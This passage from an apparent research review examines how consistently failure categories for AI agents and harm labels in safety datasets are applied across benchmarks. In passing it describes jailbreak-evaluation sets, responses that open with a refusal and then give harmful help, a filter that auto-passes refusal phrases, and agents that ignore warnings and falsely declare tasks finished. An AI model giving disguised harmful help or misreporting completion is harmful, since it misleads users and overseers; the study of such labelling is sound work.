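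The first step also depends on the prompt. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared 100 pairs of phrases that the model had written for the same failures under different prompts. In 45% of pairs the two phrases shared a concept, in 30% they differed only in how specific they were, and in 25% they named different errors. The researchers reply that error categories are inherently soft, because one mistake can reflect several underlying problems. That is a fair defence of each phrase, but it doesn't make the counts more stable. The effect on the final categories could be smaller or larger than 25%, because different phrases can be put in the same category and similar phrases can be separated.

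In a further test, a second language model was given the assigned category and another chosen at random, and asked which fitted better. It picked the assigned category 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, a random alternative is usually easy to reject, so the test provides little evidence about close calls. The mistake about the planes, for example, might also fit "Misapplication of Rule", a subcategory of "Logical Reasoning Error".

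#### Why the same authors also keep a fixed scheme

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think a scheme fitted to the data is best for many purposes, but they recommend a stable one for comparisons over time and between fields. Their results show why. For MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, ErrorMap produced five categories, and its profile of GPT-4o's errors resembled one that the benchmark's creators had made by hand. The creators attributed 35% of the errors to a lack of specific knowledge. Under ErrorAtlas, "Factual Error" accounts for only 3% of failures on MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks combined. The second figure covers more models and much more mathematics, so the difference in schemes may explain only part of the gap. Still, a reader who compared the two percentages might mistakenly conclude that models now rarely fail for lack of knowledge.

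Even with a fixed set of categories, researchers must choose how to combine datasets. In ErrorAtlas's statistics, "Missing Required Element" is the most common category at 15.6%, ahead of "Logical Reasoning Error" at 9.1%. Yet the three benchmarks that include MMLU-Pro have 947 logical reasoning errors, which alone would be 13% of about 7,000 failures. The most likely explanation is that the published percentages give every dataset equal weight, however many failures it contributed. If every failure counted equally instead, logical reasoning errors could well be the most common.

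### Editing a scheme until the raters agree

Some of MAST's developers have since moved towards refitting. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can fully list a system's failures before seeing its roles and subject. For instance, a general list won't include a science solver's error of producing a calculation that is consistent but breaks a physical law. Their method, AdaMAST, sets only three broad groups in advance: failures of the whole system, of a particular role, and of subject knowledge. It generates the categories within these groups from the system's traces.

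Four language models then test the draft scheme on five traces the method hasn't used yet. They look for errors separately and keep those that at least two models found. They then sort the errors into groups, assign categories and discuss their disagreements. AdaMAST accepts the scheme if it covers enough of the errors and the mean κ between pairs of models reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure. If not, it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

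This threshold is weaker than it sounds. It applies to broad areas, so the models could still disagree about the individual categories. With only five traces and several attempts, a poor scheme could also pass by luck. If it had a one-in-five chance of reaching 0.75 in each round, the rounds were independent, and the edits made no difference, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds.

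Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the threshold shows only that raters can apply a scheme consistently, not that the scheme is correct. To test correctness, they used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces that four software engineers had labelled under 20 handmade categories. A panel of four language models labelled the same traces twice, once with TRAIL's categories and once with 29 that AdaMAST had generated. When the labels were grouped into reasoning, planning and system failures, the panel's agreement with the engineers (κ) was 0.516 using TRAIL's categories and 0.682 using AdaMAST's. Since the panel and the prompts stayed the same, this is good evidence that refitted categories can match expert judgement better, at least across three broad areas.

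In the same experiment, researchers raised the number of models that had to agree before they counted a failure. The table gives κ with the engineers' labels at each threshold.

| Panel using AdaMAST's categories | One model of four | Two of four | Three of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from three companies | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.307 |
| GPT-5.4 four times | 0.625 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| Models from three companies, with quoted evidence and discussion | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.645 |

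With the mixed panel, a stricter rule cut agreement with the experts by more than half, presumably because it discarded real failures that only one or two models had detected. Agreement fell less with the panel made of copies of one model, because copies tend to detect the same things. GuardZoo requires unanimity but sends disputed items to people, and these results suggest that this human review is essential.

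#### What refitting costs

Cemri and colleagues built schemes for six domains and measured their overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories two schemes share by the total number of distinct categories across them. The average was 0.14. At that level, two schemes of 15 categories each would share about four, and researchers could compare only those four directly.

Cemri and colleagues take the low overlap as evidence that the domains need different categories, since otherwise the method would produce the same list each time. But the method itself may cause some of the low overlap. On one mathematics benchmark, AdaMAST generated 13, 17, 16 or 21 categories, depending on how many traces it started from. Comparing two schemes built from separate samples of the same domain would show how much overlap to expect when only the sample changes.

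When Cemri and colleagues reduced each scheme to general failures, such as looping or breaking a required format, the average overlap rose to 0.50. Researchers could compare domains on these general failures and use the remaining categories within each domain.

Refitting may also bring only a small practical benefit over a good fixed scheme. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent check its own work against a list of failures as it worked. It solved 34 of 50 problems with MAST's list and 35 with AdaMAST's, compared with 30 when it reflected in free text. In a larger test, they used failure reports to redesign a system for solving olympiad problems, which then solved 89.5% of 655 new problems with MAST and 91.9% with AdaMAST. They acknowledge that fixed lists remain strong competitors.

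### Grouping tasks by which models fail

In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them, with a small contribution from the meaning of the text, and without reading the wrong answers. Saban ran 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model had failed. These formed 25 groups, 87% of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark. GPT-5.4 then read five typical tasks from each group and gave the group a name.

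The grouping doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a definition, so differences in interpretation can't make it inconsistent. The groups also reflect a real pattern. When Saban shuffled each model's results between tasks 1,000 times, no shuffled version separated the groups as clearly as the real data did. But a repeat run produced 23 groups instead of 25, which Saban attributes to random variation in the grouping software.

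But models can fail the same tasks for different reasons. Every leading model Saban used to select the tasks failed the same 836 of the 1,253. A very hard proof and a simple problem with a wrong answer key would look the same by that measure. Missing results add to the uncertainty, because 12 of the 18 models had no results on three of the benchmarks and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. The groups can help a developer choose a small set of tasks for finding a new model's weak spots, one of the uses Saban tests, but they don't show that a group's name describes the same mistake in mathematics as in programming.

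### Broad and narrow categories

Both remedies involve deciding how finely to divide failures. Broad categories are easier to apply consistently, but the gain in agreement can be misleading, because merging categories can raise it without changing any rater's judgements. Suppose that two raters label 100 items. They agree that 50 are neither hate speech nor discrimination and that the other 50 are one or the other, but they choose the same one for only 30 of those. If each rater uses the two categories equally often, κ is 0.68. Merging the two categories raises it to 1.

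Merging can also hide the differences researchers want to find. If one dataset has 40 cases of hate speech and 10 of discrimination, and another has the reverse, a merged category shows 50 cases in both. In ErrorAtlas, the category "Inappropriate Refusal" even combines opposite mistakes, since it covers unjustified refusals but has a subcategory called "Failure to Refuse Disallowed".

Researchers can limit this loss by labelling with narrow categories and then combining the counts into broad ones. Merging categories takes only a table that maps narrow to broad, while splitting a broad category means reading the items again. They can publish the broad totals for comparison between datasets, and the narrow totals with their own agreement figures. If the narrow categories have to come from the data, they can at least ensure that each category has the same written definition in both datasets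 by pooling the failures before building the scheme, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did for 35 datasets.

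## Does agreement hold when the benchmark changes?

The three views predict different results when raters apply a scheme to a new benchmark. If good definitions carry over, agreement should stay about as high as before. If labels depend on the labelling procedure, agreement could rise or fall with the prompt and the material. If categories need refitting, raters should struggle on benchmarks the scheme wasn't built for. A fair test would use one scheme and the same raters, and report agreement separately for each benchmark. Several studies come close, but each lacks at least one of these features.

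### Six tasks, six lists of categories

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement for each of six tasks. Its dataset has 1,821 traces of agents playing text adventures (Jericho), doing household chores (AlfWorld), navigating a grid (BabyAI), running science experiments (ScienceWorld), shopping online and planning group travel. Two LLM raters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the steps where each major failure occurred and assigned it a category. The table shows how well they agreed on the steps (F1, where 1 is a perfect match) and on the category (κ).

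| Task | Categories | Average steps | Agreement on place (F1) | Agreement on category (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 9 | 106.8 | 0.525 | 0.230 |
| Jericho | 6 | 95.8 | 0.645 | 0.297 |
| AlfWorld | 9 | 44.2 | 0.732 | 0.403 |
| Group travel planning | 4 | 6.5 | 0.533 | 0.433 |
| ScienceWorld | 15 | 82.9 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
| Web shopping | 7 | 6.0 | 0.714 | 0.641 |

Each of the six tasks has its own list of categories, so the range in agreement, from 0.230 to 0.641, doesn't show whether agreement carries over from one task to another. Raters applied the web shopping categories fairly well, but the table can't show how well they would apply them to another task.

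The six lists share only three broad classes: system, strategy and operation failures. Huang and colleagues don't report agreement on these classes, and they define system failures in two ways. The main text describes them as format errors in the agent's output, while an appendix attributes them to constraints of the environment or interface. If a game rejects a well-formed command, that might be a system failure under the appendix's definition, but not under the main text's.

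Huang and colleagues attribute the low κ values for Jericho and BabyAI to more complex schemes. The category counts don't support this. ScienceWorld has the most categories and the second-highest κ, Jericho has only six categories, and the rank correlation between number of categories and κ across the six tasks is 0.04. κ is more closely related to trace length, and tends to be lower for tasks with longer traces (rank correlation −0.83). With only six tasks, though, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

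The schemes could still be complex in the knowledge they require of a rater. In Jericho, a "perception error" means the agent enters the right room but never tries the correct action. A "decision error" means it tries the correct action at the wrong time, or uses the right verb on the wrong object. To choose between them, a rater has to know how to solve that part of the game.

#### Agreeing on the place but not the category

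The raters often found the same failure but named it differently. In Jericho, they agreed fairly well on where failures occurred (F1 = 0.645), but κ for the category was only 0.297. Unlike κ, F1 doesn't correct for chance, so the gap between the two scores has no direct meaning. How the tasks rank on each measure is more informative. AlfWorld has the best agreement on location but only middling agreement on category, while ScienceWorld has the worst agreement on location and the second-best on category.

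The κ values leave out many disagreements. Huang and colleagues calculated κ only for failures that both raters had marked as major. Two marked failures matched only if the steps they shared made up at least half of all the steps that either rater had marked. If one rater marked steps 10 to 19 and the other marked steps 15 to 24, the failures wouldn't match, because they share only five of 15 steps. If each rater marked 100 major failures in ScienceWorld, only about 51 would match, and κ would cover only those 51.

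Both raters also started from the same draft, in which fixed rules had proposed categories. A shared draft should raise agreement, which makes a κ of 0.230 more worrying. But the raters could invent new categories, and κ would fall if they gave the same new failure different names.

A human expert settled the conflicts over major failures, so the final labels may be better than you would expect from these figures. But we can't tell from the dataset how common each failure is, because Huang and colleagues kept a trace only if it added a failure they didn't already have. For example, if they had a trace of an agent stuck walking between a yard and an office, they discarded later traces with the same loop and looked for loops elsewhere. The number of loops in the dataset therefore depends mostly on how many different loops they found, not on how often agents get stuck.

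#### How the mix of failures affects agreement

Agreement can change between benchmarks that have different mixes of failures, even if raters handle each kind of failure equally well on both. Huang and colleagues tested a rule that decides whether an agent has avoided repeating an earlier failure. The rule matched the reference verdicts for 88.6% of operation failures, which happen at a single step, and 74.2% of strategy failures, which unfold over many steps. At those rates, it would match about 86% of the time on a benchmark where 80% of failures were operation failures, and about 77% of the time on one where 80% were strategy failures.

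An LLM judge's accuracy can also vary across benchmarks. Huang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which steps contained a failure and asked it to choose the category. Its choice matched the final label for 69.5% of ScienceWorld failures but only 37.2% of travel-planning failures, even though travel planning has four categories and ScienceWorld has 15.

### One scheme on two web benchmarks

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, come closer to a fair test. They ran three multi-agent frameworks on multi-step web tasks, 167 from WebArena-Verified and 33 from AssistantBench, which produced 536 failures. The same three people independently labelled every failure, using four categories adapted from six of MAST's. A failure could have more than one category.

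| Category | Fleiss' κ (95% interval) | Share of failures in the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task-constraint violation | 0.696 (0.617–0.769) | 82% |
| Repeated or stalled progress | 0.374 (0.306–0.440) | 54% |
| Unresolved runtime condition | 0.718 (0.671–0.764) | 54% |
| Plan, action and outcome inconsistent | 0.688 (0.628–0.745) | 87% |

Three of the four values are close to 0.7, which is respectable for a new team using adapted definitions. They are below the 0.79 that MAST's developers reported for unfamiliar systems, but that figure pools all the categories.

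The low agreement on repeated or stalled progress is surprising because repetition seems easy to observe, but raters also have to decide whether the second attempt was reasonable. Luan and colleagues added a rule that repetition counts only once it is clear from the trace that the current plan can't succeed. This excludes a single justified retry and a retry with new information. The category also covers agents that don't recognise when to stop, which may account for some of the disagreement.

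#### How the final labels changed the count

A fourth annotator read the traces and the first three annotators' labels, then decided the final labels. This had a large effect on the category "repeated or stalled progress". The fourth annotator assigned it to 288 failures, including 86 where none of the first three had marked it.

The published figures also show how often the first three raters used the category. Pairs of them agreed on it 79.2% of the time, with a κ of 0.374, which implies that they would agree 66.8% of the time by chance. Raters would reach that level by marking either 21% or 79% of failures, and the final counts rule out 79%. The category therefore covers about 21% of failures in the average rater's labels, where it is by far the rarest of the four, and 54% in the final labels, where it is almost level with unresolved runtime conditions, which has 289.

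The κ values measure agreement among the first three raters, but anyone who uses the dataset will count the final labels, which depend on the fourth annotator's judgment. That annotator saw everyone's evidence and may well have been right. Measuring the reliability of the final labels would still require a second person to repeat the fourth annotator's work.

The raters' agreement also depended on what they had to decide. All three chose the same main category for 86% of failures and the same location for 74%, but they chose the same full set of categories for only 52%. Researchers who count every category that applies to a trace, as MAST's developers do, rely on the judgement on which the raters agreed least.

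#### What the pooled figures can hide

Luan and colleagues calculated these agreement figures for all 536 failures together. Because 462 of those come from WebArena-Verified and only 74 from AssistantBench, poor agreement on AssistantBench would barely affect the total. For example, pairs of raters agreed on the main category 89.9% of the time, which could result from 92% agreement on WebArena-Verified and 76% on AssistantBench.

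### When the agent changes with the benchmark

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also applied one scheme to two benchmarks. Annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces from GAIA and SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software projects. Deshpande and colleagues checked agreement on a separate set of 63 traces and describe it as high.

Cemri and colleagues compared AdaMAST's categories with TRAIL's on only the 117 GAIA traces, so their result does not show how AdaMAST's categories would perform on the SWE-bench traces.

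The main text of *TRAIL* gives category shares for the two benchmarks combined. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a later paper that uses the same data, reports 570 errors in the GAIA traces, leaving 271 errors in 31 traces for SWE-bench. Based on those totals alone, the two categories could make up anywhere from 14% to 62% of the GAIA errors, so the combined share is of little use for estimating the share in either benchmark.

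Which benchmark has the higher error rate depends on whether errors are counted per trace or per token. SWE-bench traces have about 8.7 errors each and GAIA traces about 4.9. But SWE-bench traces are longer, with an average of 617,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) compared with 287,000. Per 100,000 tokens, SWE-bench traces have about 1.4 errors and GAIA traces about 1.7.

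Even a full breakdown by benchmark couldn't show that the benchmark caused a difference, because the agents differ as well. The GAIA traces come from a team of agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, while the SWE-bench traces come from a single agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the SWE-bench traces also contain more tool calls per task. A single agent can't make some mistakes that a team can, which is also why AdaMAST generated 13 role-specific categories for one multi-agent system and none for a simple solver and verifier.

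Deshpande and colleagues also gave the SWE-bench agent extra instructions, such as limits on the length of its output, to provoke more errors. In one example, the agent prints an entire result despite an instruction to print no more than 500 characters. An agent without that limit can't make this error. Categories can also overlap. The annotators labelled this error a failure to handle context, but the scheme's category for failing to follow instructions would fit at least as well.

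#### Judges that change places

Deshpande and colleagues tested LLM judges on both sets of traces. The table shows five judges' F1 scores for identifying error categories. Three other judges couldn't process the SWE-bench traces because the traces were too long.

| Judge | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.389 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.337 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.218 | 0.166 |
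| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.122 | 0.191 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.041 | 0.050 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge on GAIA, came fourth of five on SWE-bench, and its score fell by more than half. A researcher who had chosen it for its GAIA results would have had no warning of this. Scores tended to be lower on longer traces, which probably explains part of the fall. Llama 4 Maverick rose from fourth to second. Some of this reordering could be chance, because there were only 31 SWE-bench traces. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

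### Borrowed reliability figures

Researchers who use an existing scheme can cite the agreement its developers reported instead of fully measuring agreement on their own data. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) does some of both. It studies systems in which a cheap model does the work and can ask a stronger model, the advisor, for guidance. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned a main MAST category to each of more than 1,600 failed traces from SWE-bench Verified, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench.

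The researchers checked the judge by labelling 40 traces by hand, and agreed with it on 35 (87.5%). They also cite as a reference point the 94% accuracy and κ of 0.77 that MAST's developers reported for their own judge.

The borrowed figures show that one LLM judge could apply MAST well to the traces MAST's developers had collected. They are weak evidence about Sowietzki and colleagues' labels, because the judge, the agents and most of the tasks are different. The type of judgement also differs, since MAST's judge decided whether each of 14 categories applied, while the 40-trace check concerned the choice of one main category.

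The 87.5% and 94% figures aren't comparable because they are scored differently. A judge that picks the wrong main category makes two mistakes on the yes-or-no scale, because it marks one category that it shouldn't and misses another. Five wrong choices in 40 traces would be ten mistakes in 560 decisions, an accuracy of 98%. That doesn't make the new judge better than the old one, since choosing one main category is a different task from finding every category that applies.

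#### What the local check adds

The 40-trace check is more relevant than the borrowed figures because it tests the actual judge on the actual traces. But it is small, so the 95% confidence interval for its result of 35 out of 40 is wide, from 74% to 94%. Sowietzki and colleagues group the results by how the system used the advisor, with ten traces in each condition, and don't report them by benchmark, so readers can't tell whether the judge was as accurate on customer service as on software.

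The judge and the researchers agreed on all ten traces in which the cheap model worked alone. On SWE-bench, however, 86% of the failures in that condition belonged to MAST's verification group, so ten matches provide little evidence that the judge can recognise the other groups. Agreement was lowest, at seven out of ten, for ARIA, the researchers' own method, which learns when to consult the advisor.

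The disagreements mostly involved "Incorrect verification" and "Ignored other agent's input". They mattered because the paper's main finding about failures concerns the balance between these two categories. The table shows the shares of SWE-bench failures under four ways of deciding when to consult the advisor.

| Who or what decides | Consultations per run | Verification failures | Ignored other agent's input |
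|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own coordinating agent | 0.41 | 83% | 0% |
| Chance | 2.53 | 68% | 16% |
| Fixed rules | 2.75 | 46% | 47% |
| ARIA | 2.78 | 34% | 58% |

#### A difference that is probably real

Across all their experiments, Sowietzki and colleagues found "Ignored other agent's input" in 17.3% of cases, compared with 1.9% in MAST's data. These percentages may have different denominators, since MAST's figure is a share of marks, not of traces. If MAST's traces had two to two and a half marks each, 1.9% of marks would be about 4% or 5% of traces, and most of the gap would remain.

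Much of the remaining gap is probably real, since a system that gives agents more advice at critical moments also gives them more opportunities to ignore it. In the table, the share rises from 0% to 58% while the benchmark, scheme and judge stay the same. The number of cases also rises, from about 16 in 150 runs with randomly timed advice to about 45 with ARIA, although the number of consultations was similar. The researchers also read traces in which the advisor's last message had warned that the work was off track. In every one, the advice had reached the cheap model, which made no correction and declared the task finished.

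The size of the increase is less certain. The judge is the same model as the advisor, so its labels may be biased toward treating the advice as good and the cheap model as at fault for not following it. If three in ten of the judge's labels for ARIA were wrong, and all of the errors were false labels of ignored advice, the share would fall from 58% to 28%, still above the 16% for randomly timed advice. But ten traces are too few to rule out an error rate as high as 60%, which would be enough to eliminate the difference.

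Comparisons between the three benchmarks are weaker. Some Terminal-Bench runs crashed without leaving a usable trace, so those failures could not be judged. On τ²-bench, ARIA left only eight failures to label, so a single one would change a category's share by 12.5 percentage points. Sowietzki and colleagues caution that a failure profile describes a whole system, including how its agents communicate, and shouldn't be attributed to the models alone.

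### A test that could settle the question

The design described earlier, in which one team labels random samples from both benchmarks under the same instructions, would test directly whether agreement holds. The raters should be new to the scheme. The same agents should have produced the traces on both benchmarks, as in Luan and colleagues' study, so that a change of agent can't explain the result. For each category, the researchers would publish the raters' labels on each benchmark and a confidence interval for the difference in agreement between benchmarks.

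The interval matters because small samples can make two very different results look alike. Suppose two raters agree on about 82% of traces from each benchmark. With 100 traces per benchmark, the 95% interval for the difference in agreement would extend about 11 percentage points in either direction. With 400, it would extend about five. For a category that covers half the failures, the margins for the difference in κ would be about 0.21 and 0.11. They would be wider for rare categories, and κ could also change just because a category is rarer on one benchmark.

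A study of this kind is affordable. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace and earned $12.66 for it. At that rate, two raters could each label 100 traces from each of two benchmarks in a combined 200 to 270 hours, for about $5,000 in total. The larger version would cost about $20,000.

If agreement were much lower on one benchmark, the researchers could clarify the instructions, add better examples, and have new raters label another sample. Higher agreement on that sample would suggest that the labelling procedure was at fault. If agreement stayed low, the categories themselves would probably need to be revised.

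Luan and colleagues released the three raters' original labels for all 536 failures, so anyone can calculate agreement separately for WebArena-Verified and AssistantBench without collecting new labels. The comparison would be rough because only 74 of the failures come from AssistantBench. For repeated or stalled progress, it could probably detect only differences in κ of about 0.2 or more.

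## Do safety categories mean the same thing in different safety datasets?

Safety datasets have no test or answer key that determines whether an item is unsafe, so raters can disagree even about that, often because raters for two datasets were asked to judge different things. In most agent studies, a test or an answer key determines whether a task failed, and raters only have to decide how it failed.

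### One refused request in six datasets

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make methamphetamine, and the chatbot refuses.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a team of more than 70 crowdworkers label the question-answer pairs in *BeaverTails*. The workers checked each pair as a whole against 14 harm categories and could call it safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all of them, meaning it neither led to harm nor encouraged it. A pair therefore counts as safe if the answer is a refusal, however dangerous the question.

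WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety filters, has separate labels for whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the model refused. AEGIS2.0 has labels for the prompt, the response and the whole exchange. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIMS, a smaller dataset built from WildGuardMix prompts. Its annotators saw only the prompt and judged what the user was trying to achieve.

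Two other datasets are designed to test chatbots. HarmBench records whether an attempt to extract harmful content succeeded. XSTest checks whether a model refuses dangerous prompts but answers harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer.

| Dataset | What the label describes | The refused request |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Question and answer together | Safe |
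| AEGIS2.0 | Exchange; prompt; response | Unsafe; unsafe; safe |
| WildGuardMix | Prompt; response; refusal | Harmful; harmless; yes |
| AIMS | Prompt alone | Harmful |
| HarmBench | Success of the attack | Failed attack |
| XSTest | Whether the model reacted correctly | Correct refusal |

BeaverTails and AEGIS2.0 both label the whole exchange, but their labels still don't mean the same thing. BeaverTails annotators judged whether the exchange left any risk, while AEGIS2.0 counts an exchange as unsafe if the prompt is harmful, even if the model refuses. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, 20% of the exchanges are unsafe under the BeaverTails rule and 100% under the AEGIS2.0 rule. If the developer improves the model so that it refuses 95, the BeaverTails figure falls to 5% and the AEGIS2.0 figure stays at 100%.

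The share of question-answer pairs labeled unsafe also depends on which model gave the answers. Ji and colleagues generated the answers for the first BeaverTails release with Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and 57% of the pairs were labeled unsafe. They also tested four models on 140 provocative prompts, and the two Alpaca models gave fewer safe answers than Vicuna-7B, another open model. Using Vicuna-7B to answer the same BeaverTails questions would therefore have produced a smaller share of unsafe pairs.

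Researchers can convert some of these labels into others. From WildGuardMix's three labels, they can tell that the refused request would be safe under BeaverTails' rule. They can't recover WildGuardMix's labels from a BeaverTails label, because a pair labeled safe may contain either a harmful question with a good answer or a harmless question. Researchers can therefore make more comparisons with a dataset that labels prompts and responses separately than with one that gives each pair a single label.

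### Different borders between categories

Two datasets may both label an item unsafe but put it in different categories. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov et al., 2026) reproduces a summary of the safety standard published by MLCommons, an industry consortium. In that summary, a methamphetamine recipe is a non-violent crime, along with fraud and hacking, while in BeaverTails it comes under "Drug Abuse, Weapons, Banned Substance". Cruelty to animals is a violent crime in the MLCommons summary but has its own category in BeaverTails.

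BeaverTails' violence category has a broader name than WildGuardMix's, and it is broad in practice too. Ji and colleagues noticed that workers often chose it together with "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior", despite the apparent contradiction. They explain that the violence category also covers incitement to radicalisation and detailed instructions for crimes that need no physical force.

Workers could choose several categories for one pair, and the correlation between the hate speech and discrimination labels was 0.408. Both categories would appear less often in a dataset that allows only one category per item.

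The datasets also differ in who labelled them. In the first BeaverTails release, one crowdworker judged each pair, and a quality-control team then re-evaluated the work. In the larger second release, each pair received 3.34 judgements on average, and the workers agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. With 55% of the labels unsafe, that corresponds to a κ of about 0.63. Ferrao and colleagues report that automated labellers produced WildGuardMix's original labels, while AEGIS2.0 combines labels from people and LLM judges.

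#### An older warning from hate speech research

Researchers who study online abuse found inconsistent categories across datasets before chatbots were common. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (2020), Fortuna, Soler and Wanner compared the categories of six public datasets by measuring how similar the words in them were. They also ran a commercial toxicity detector on all six, and its performance varied by category and dataset. They concluded that most of the datasets were incompatible because their builders defined equivalent concepts in many different ways.

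The same researchers later trained classifiers on nine English datasets and tested each classifier on the other datasets. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic" or "offensive" generalized better than those trained on "hate speech". This fits the pattern in MAST, where broad distinctions seemed more consistent than fine ones. This evidence is indirect, though, because a classifier can also fail on a new dataset when the topics or slang differ, even if both sets of raters used the same definition.

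### Applying one policy to eight benchmarks

One remedy is to judge every dataset by the same policy. Suleymanov and colleagues did this with 1,785 items from eight benchmarks. In their system, CourtGuard, one language model argues that a response breaks the policy, a second defends the response, and a third gives the verdict. The models use passages retrieved from the MLCommons standard and OpenAI's usage policies. When CourtGuard's verdict differed from a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers changed the label only if all three accepted CourtGuard's reasoning.

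Suleymanov and colleagues report flip rates for only two of the benchmarks. The rate is 14.67% (22 of 150 sampled items) for BeaverTails and 14.44% (39 of 270) for ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Their other results show that at least 96 labels (5.4%) changed across all eight datasets. One version of CourtGuard matched 1,523 of the original labels and 1,619 of the corrected ones, though its verdicts stayed the same. BeaverTails and ToxicChat contain less than a quarter of the items, but if the total was close to this minimum, they account for nearly two-thirds of the changes.

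At least 57 labels changed from unsafe to safe and at least 39 from safe to unsafe, so the total share of unsafe items fell only slightly, from 45.8% to 44.8%.

The correction rate for BeaverTails may not apply to the full dataset. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that about 140 of the 150 sampled items (93%) had an unsafe label, compared with 55% in the second release. All five BeaverTails corrections that Suleymanov and colleagues print change an unsafe label to safe. If every correction did this, about 16% of the unsafe labels were corrected. At that rate, about 9% of all labels would be corrected in a sample with the second release's mix of safe and unsafe pairs.

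#### Why the labels changed

Suleymanov and colleagues give five main causes: different units of annotation, different purposes, mismatched categories, borderline items and missing responses.

Two of these causes occur together in ToxicChat. Its labels record whether a conversation is toxic and whether the user tried to trick the chatbot, and some of its records contain no response. An empty response can't help anyone do harm, so CourtGuard's policy classifies the item as safe, but the original label may still reflect what the user wrote. The same conflict arises when a user tries to trick the chatbot and it refuses.

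HarmBench shows how a dataset's purpose affects its labels. It was designed to test whether attacks work, so it counts an attack as successful only if the response is an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour. A safety policy may also forbid partial help. One HarmBench response was labelled safe even though it described precursors and steps for making fentanyl to a user who claimed to be a researcher. The three reviewers agreed that the response gave more help than common knowledge would, and the label was changed to unsafe.

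Some categories also have no counterpart, such as "Controversial Topics, Politics" in BeaverTails, which resembles nothing in the MLCommons summary. When a user asked whether Trump voters were part of a cult, the model answered that they were a diverse group and that it would be wrong to call them that. BeaverTails labels the answer unsafe, perhaps because the topic is controversial, but it is safe under the common policy.

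Suleymanov and colleagues attribute most of the BeaverTails flips to such category differences and to judging question and answer together. The second explanation is doubtful, because CourtGuard also judges the response in the context of the prompt, and both approaches label a refused request safe. The printed examples don't involve refused requests. In one, a user asks about foxglove, and the model describes the plant and warns that it is toxic. In another, the user asks about the demographics of taxi drivers. It is hard to think of a policy that would forbid these answers, so the unsafe labels look more like mistakes by raters.

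Some of the corrections are also debatable. A HarmBench prompt asked for detailed instructions for finding chop shops (garages that break up stolen cars) in Los Angeles, including organisations to contact. The model suggested contacting the police and the motor vehicle department and asking at junkyards. The reviewers changed the label from safe to unsafe because they saw this as practical help in locating chop shops. Three other reviewers could easily have decided that advice to call the police was harmless.

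#### A check that favours the system behind it

CourtGuard's developers had reason to hope the benchmarks' labels were wrong, because every label they changed in CourtGuard's favour removed one of its errors. Before the check, CourtGuard's best version matched 1,527 labels, and a rival method, in which several copies of a language model vote, matched 1,529. After the check, CourtGuard matched 1,619 and the rival matched 1,593.

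Still, the gains of two other systems suggest that many of the corrections were reasonable, or at least that several models read the items in the same way. The rival method gained 64 matches and WildGuard, a conventional safety filter, gained 70, although neither was used to choose which labels to review. All three reviewers also had to agree before a label was changed.

But the reviewers looked only at labels that CourtGuard disputed. If a label was wrong and CourtGuard made the same mistake, nobody reviewed the label, and both still count as correct. The flip rates are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how many labels conflict with the policy, and CourtGuard's final accuracy is probably too high.

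Suleymanov and colleagues found responses that open with a refusal and then provide the harmful help anyway. The check is especially likely to miss labeling errors on these responses. CourtGuard automatically passes any response that contains a standard refusal phrase, without a debate, so the check can't find the error if a benchmark also labels the response safe.

In a fairer version, the reviewers would judge a random sample of labels before seeing CourtGuard's argument. The sample would include labels that CourtGuard accepted, and the reviewers would be less likely to adopt its reasoning.

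#### A shorter policy, and then a longer one

Suleymanov and colleagues made the common policy by condensing the 53-page MLCommons standard to five pages, so that the system would find relevant passages more easily. For each item, the system retrieved three passages of up to 1,024 characters, which is less than a page of text. Condensing a policy is more likely to remove exceptions than definitions, and exceptions often decide borderline cases.

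The choice of policy also affected the verdicts. When CourtGuard used only the MLCommons summary, one version matched 84.0% of the labels in JailJudge, a benchmark with categories similar to those of MLCommons. Adding OpenAI's policies raised the figure to 88.7%, with the same items, model and debate. Another team could apply a different pair of policies just as carefully and get different flip rates.

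#### The same policy on different material

People can also apply one policy more consistently to some material than to other material. In a separate study, Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators use the MLCommons policy to label nine sets of responses, which came from different methods of eliciting harmful answers. The average κ was 0.786, but κ varied widely between sets.

| Set | κ | All raters agreed |
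|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.893 | 93% |
| GCG | 0.725 | 80% |
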